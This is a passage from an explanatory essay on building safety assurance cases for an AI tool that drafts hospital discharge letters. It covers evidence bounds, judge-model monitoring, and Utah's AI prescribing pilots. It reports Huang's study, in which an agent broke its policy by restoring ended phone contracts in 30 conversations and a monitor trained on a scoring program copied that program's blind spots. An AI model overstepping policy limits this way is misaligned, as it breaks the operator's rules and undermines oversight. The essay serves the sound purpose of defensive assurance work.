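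AMLAS was designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before release, especially classifiers. A discharge letter has no equivalent of the smallest box, because thousands of different letters could be correct. The hospital can list the medicines and warnings that must appear, but it can't fully specify "clear without being falsely reassuring". *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out that AMLAS always bases its safety requirements on performance and robustness. Failures that nobody thought to measure will therefore not appear in the results.

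The stages on data and training fit even less well. The hospital did not train the base model and probably can't see what the vendor trained it on. It can't produce the records AMLAS requires, or rule out that the model saw public test letters during training. The vendor can also replace the model. Hawkins and colleagues want developers to repeat the deployment stage for every update, but a hospital can do this only if it knows about the update. Its contract should therefore require notice of changes and, if possible, let it keep using the old version during retesting.

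The rest of AMLAS still works for text. Its safety assessment starts from possible harms to people, keeps the verification data away from the developers, and covers the people who check the output. Hawkins and colleagues also warn about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily, which matters a great deal when a nurse is the last person to check the output.

### The case for the discharge letters

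The hospital's top claim could add a reading-level target, also invented, to its limit of one failure in a thousand. It would then state that at least 90% of letters reach a sixth-grade reading level and that fewer than one in a thousand reaches a patient with a medicine or warning missing or altered. The operating conditions are still English letters from general medicine, one model version at fixed settings, and a nurse who compares every draft with the original.

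The strategy is to divide the top claim into six subclaims.

| Subclaim | Main evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Attribute:** at least 90% of letters reach grade 6, and patients understand them | reading scores, and interviews in which patients say which pills to take and when | letters score well but patients misunderstand them |
| **Content:** at most 0.72% of drafts have a medicine or warning missing or altered | clinicians compare 1,000 random drafts with the originals | the clinicians missed faults |
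| **Shifts:** no group of letters within the operating conditions does much worse | separate results for groups chosen in advance, such as very long stays | a kind of letter that was not in the test |
| **Evaluator:** the judge model used for monitoring flags at least 90% of letters with a missing warning | 200 letters from which clinicians deleted a warning | real omissions are harder to detect than deleted warnings |
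| **Human review:** nurses miss at most 13.7% of faulty drafts | 50 faulty letters hidden among the drafts, across all nurses and shifts | nurses recognise the planted letters, or check less carefully when busy |
| **Response to failure:** staff can stop the tool within an hour | a drill with a deliberately broken version | nobody on the night shift has the authority to stop it |

The limit of one in a thousand depends on both the content and human-review subclaims. Suppose the clinicians find two faulty letters among the 1,000 drafts. With 97.5% confidence, the tool's fault rate is at most 0.72%, which is seven times the limit. The nurses miss two of the 50 planted letters, so their miss rate is at most 13.7%, again with 97.5% confidence. The share of letters that reach patients with a fault is then at most

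0.72% × 13.7% = 0.099%

which is only just below 0.1%. Each bound has up to a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the result holds with at least 95% confidence. One more faulty draft, or one more miss by a nurse, would have put it over the limit. If the clinicians had found nine faulty drafts, about the rate of clinically significant errors that Alabed and colleagues report for radiology, the bound would have been 0.23%.

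Without the nurses' results, the clinicians would have had to read at least 3,000 letters. But the calculation assumes that nurses notice real omissions as often as planted ones. If they miss half of the real ones, the bound rises to 0.36%. The hospital should therefore base its planted faults on the tool's real mistakes as soon as it has collected enough of them.

### A subclaim that fails in Tigrinya

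The judge model checks letters after release, so the hospital can notice if the tool gets worse. It flags 190 of the 200 English letters with a deleted warning. Its true sensitivity is therefore at least 91%, with 95% confidence, and the evaluator subclaim passes.

The hospital then repeats the test in Tigrinya. Bilingual clinicians delete a warning from each of 100 good letters, and the judge flags 58. This is too far below 90% to be explained by chance. The judge would overlook about four in ten missing warnings, so a low flag rate would be no reassurance.

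The human-review subclaim fails too if the ward's nurses can't read Tigrinya. Their 48 catches out of 50 are evidence about English letters only.

The English claim is unaffected, but the hospital can't add "or Tigrinya" to its operating conditions. It can make a narrower claim that relies on a bilingual clinician to compare every Tigrinya letter with the original before it goes out, and that doesn't count the judge's results as evidence. If no bilingual clinician is available, staff use the professionally translated sentences and an interpreter instead of the tool.

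### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Suppose a tool that drops too many warnings has a 10% chance of passing a test. Its chance of passing two independent tests is only 1%. But if both tests use the same judge, and 8 of those 10 percentage points come from a type of omission that the judge can't detect, its chance of passing both is still about 8%. The second pass then adds almost no evidence, although a reader who saw two passes would probably feel much more confident.

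Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, examined 456 recorded conversations in which an AI agent handled telephone customers' problems. A benchmark's scoring program had marked 231 of them as failures, and Huang trained a monitor on those marks to warn of failures early. The monitor and the scoring program both flagged 161 conversations, compared with 93 expected if they had been independent. This is mostly because the monitor had learned to copy the scoring program, so their agreement does little to confirm that either is right.

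The scoring program and the monitor trained on its marks also missed the same problem. The agent's policy banned it from restoring a phone line whose contract had ended, but it did so in 30 conversations. The scoring program checked only the final outcome and passed 22 of them. The monitor caught none of the 30. When Huang trained the monitor on breaches of this rule instead, it caught 22 of the 30, but 42 of its 64 alarms were false.

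A shared dataset creates the same problem. If two evaluators test the tool on letters by the same three doctors, neither will learn how it handles a fourth doctor's abbreviations. A human check can also depend on a shared source. If the program that makes the nurse's checklist uses the same model as the letter writer and both misread an abbreviation, the letter will match the list and she will tick the wrong item.

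For each piece of evidence, the case should record the evaluator, the letters and the source of the labels. If two pieces of evidence share any of these, the case needs to include an explanation of why a mistake in the shared part would not affect both.

### Matching the evidence to the deployment

Huang's framework defines a deployment as a language model with its settings, a prompt, a set of policy documents, tools, permissions and an environment, which includes the users and the mix of tasks. A change to any of these makes a new deployment. Evidence from the old deployment doesn't count for the new one without a separate argument for transferring it.

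The rule on restoring phone lines shows why. Huang added a gate, a program that checks the agent's proposed actions and refuses forbidden ones. When Huang replayed the recorded conversations, the gate rejected all 30 forbidden restorations that the original agent had made. As long as every restoration passes through the gate, the gated agent can't break the rule as it applies to recorded contracts. This guarantee applies only to the agent with the gate.

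The results for the original agent don't transfer to the gated one either. The original agent kept seven of the 20 policy rules in every conversation where they applied, but nobody has seen what the agent does after a refusal, and it might respond by breaking one of those seven. Huang's ledger, a table of every requirement and the evidence for it, therefore lists no evidence yet that the gated agent keeps the rules the gate doesn't enforce.

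The same thing would happen if the hospital added the constrained-decoding rule that guarantees every medicine is named. The model might list a medicine at the end without its instructions, or write longer sentences. The old reading scores and the clinicians' 1,000 comparisons came from a tool without that rule.

If the hospital applied Huang's principle to every small change, it would never finish testing. Moving the hospital's logo probably doesn't affect the text, so one sentence is enough to argue that the old evidence still applies. Switching to a new language model requires much more justification. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a 2026 survey about robots, makes the same point more flexibly, saying that developers can't presume that evidence remains valid after a "material change". The hospital should decide in advance which changes are material, because people will be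 tempted to call an update minor once it has been made.

Huang's ledger also sorts requirements into three groups: those the evidence has established, those it has not established but some method could check, and those no available method can check. For the hospital, "the letter doesn't frighten the patient into stopping a medicine" might start in the last group. Listing it there is better than omitting it for lack of a test. In Huang's study, 49 conversations passed every check, but Huang does not count them as evidence that the agent behaved properly, because it may have failed in ways the checks didn't cover.

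### Evidence after release

The operating conditions protect patients only if somebody notices when they no longer hold. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car whose pedestrian detector works only in daylight. The car measures the light and returns control to the driver when it gets too dark.

The hospital can start with simple checks, using a program to stop any letter that comes from an unlisted ward, isn't in English, isn't on the template, or has an attached file. Hawkins and colleagues also suggest using statistics to check that inputs remain close to the training data. The hospital doesn't have the base model's training data, but it can compare each new letter with those in its own tests and send the most unusual ones to a doctor. This won't catch a concept shift, such as new guidance on a drug, because the letters look the same as before.

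Clinicians should also read a random sample of released letters, including ones that the judge passed. Suppose they read 200 a month. If the share of released letters with a fault jumps to 1%, ten times the limit, they have an 87% chance of finding at least one that month. If it rises only to 0.3%, the chance is 45%. A sample this size can therefore reveal a serious breakdown quickly but may miss a smaller one for months.

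The nurses' corrections are a better early warning, because the nurses check every draft and faults are more common before their review. At 5,000 letters a month and a fault rate of 0.2%, they should correct about ten drafts a month. Twenty corrections in a month would be very unlikely by chance. A fall to two would be harder to interpret, since the tool may have improved or the nurses may have become less attentive, but the planted letters can help show which.

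The hospital should write down what will trigger a retest:

- the vendor changes the model, or the hospital changes the prompt, settings or template
- a new ward, language or drug guideline comes into use
- the nurses' corrections or the number of unusual letters pass a fixed limit
- one patient suffers serious harm that a letter may have caused

A vendor might change the model without warning, so the hospital can also run the same 50 old letters through the tool every night. Some variation is normal if the settings allow randomness, but a sudden change in length, wording or reading grade is a reason for staff to contact the vendor.

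Staff also need a fallback for when they stop the tool. Sending nothing is unsafe because patients would go home without instructions. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives a similar example of a robot that could cause harm by stopping suddenly while carrying a load. The hospital could send the doctor's original letter and have a nurse explain the medicines in person. That takes time, so the hospital needs to know how many letters its staff could handle this way in a day.

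### Staged review in Utah

The hospital could relax its checks in stages instead of starting at full scale. Utah is trying this with a much riskier use of AI. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which software from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, the AI issues the prescription and a physician reviews it afterwards. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

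The limits on the software's use resemble operating conditions. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that the software prescribes only topical treatments for mild to moderate acne, and that patients with severe or complex cases go to a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with the company and the state's licensing division (*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) lasts 12 months and covers only the services described in the company's proposal. All parties have to sign any amendment.

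The case counts can't show much about rare harm. If physicians find no serious error in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be 3%, and after 500 cases without one it could still be 0.6%. Those rates may be acceptable for a letter about acne cream, where most mistakes are mild and reversible, but not for one about warfarin. The early stages are still useful for finding common faults while a physician can correct them.

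An earlier Utah pilot, in which AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, has larger stages. Physicians review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. About three months after launch, a clinician still had to authorise every request. In an update on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents but said it was too early for firm conclusions.

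The Doctronic pilot also shows how hard it is to get independent evidence. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the results for the first five months came from the company's own physicians, who reviewed what its AI had done. Even careful reviewers could share their employer's view of what counts as an error. The state has since begun its own review.

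If the hospital copied Utah's final stage and had nurses check only a weekly sample, it could no longer support its top claim, because the 0.099% bound depends on a nurse checking every draft. Without that check, the bound is 0.72%, or up to 36 faulty letters out of 5,000 a month. The hospital could still reduce checking in stages by adding a second clinician, who would read every letter after the nurse at first and only a sample later.

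### Criticisms of assurance cases

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has criticised safety cases for encouraging this confirmation bias and thinks engineers should look for ways the system could be dangerous.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, even though the aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded that the people involved in the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

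Supporters reply that a good case includes defeaters and that someone independent should look for them. This probably helps, but only if that person can delay the release. The hospital could ask a pharmacist from another hospital to spend two days looking for letters that make the tool fail, and publish the findings in the case.

Another objection is that assurance cases can give a false impression of precision. The figure of 0.099% depends on two missed letters out of 50 and on an untested assumption about how closely planted faults resemble real ones, so it is less exact than it looks. Some engineers also calculate a confidence score for the whole argument. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA showed in 2017 that such methods can give implausible results.

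The usual approach is to show the inputs and distinguish measured numbers from guesses. Huang combines measured bounds by adding up the chances that each is wrong, which doesn't require assuming independence. If all six of the hospital's subclaims had 95% confidence, this rule would guarantee only 70% confidence that all six hold. Several of the subclaims, such as the staff's ability to stop the tool at night, have no meaningful confidence level, so the hospital shouldn't invent one to complete the sum.

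Yu and colleagues cite an air traffic control system whose safety case can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. Reviewers of such cases have to search for the argument and may check the presentation instead of the reasoning. Writing the case also takes time that could go into testing, and there seems to be little experimental evidence that a formal case makes a system safer than the same hours of extra testing would.

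That is a good reason to keep the case short. The hospital's argument could fit on a few pages that link to the test results, the nurses' corrections and the list of retest triggers. Staff would then have a practical reason to read it whenever the tool changes.

Yu and colleagues used language models to review assurance cases and found that the models could identify some weaknesses. The models also reported problems that did not exist and often gave advice too general to be useful, so human reviewers were still necessary.
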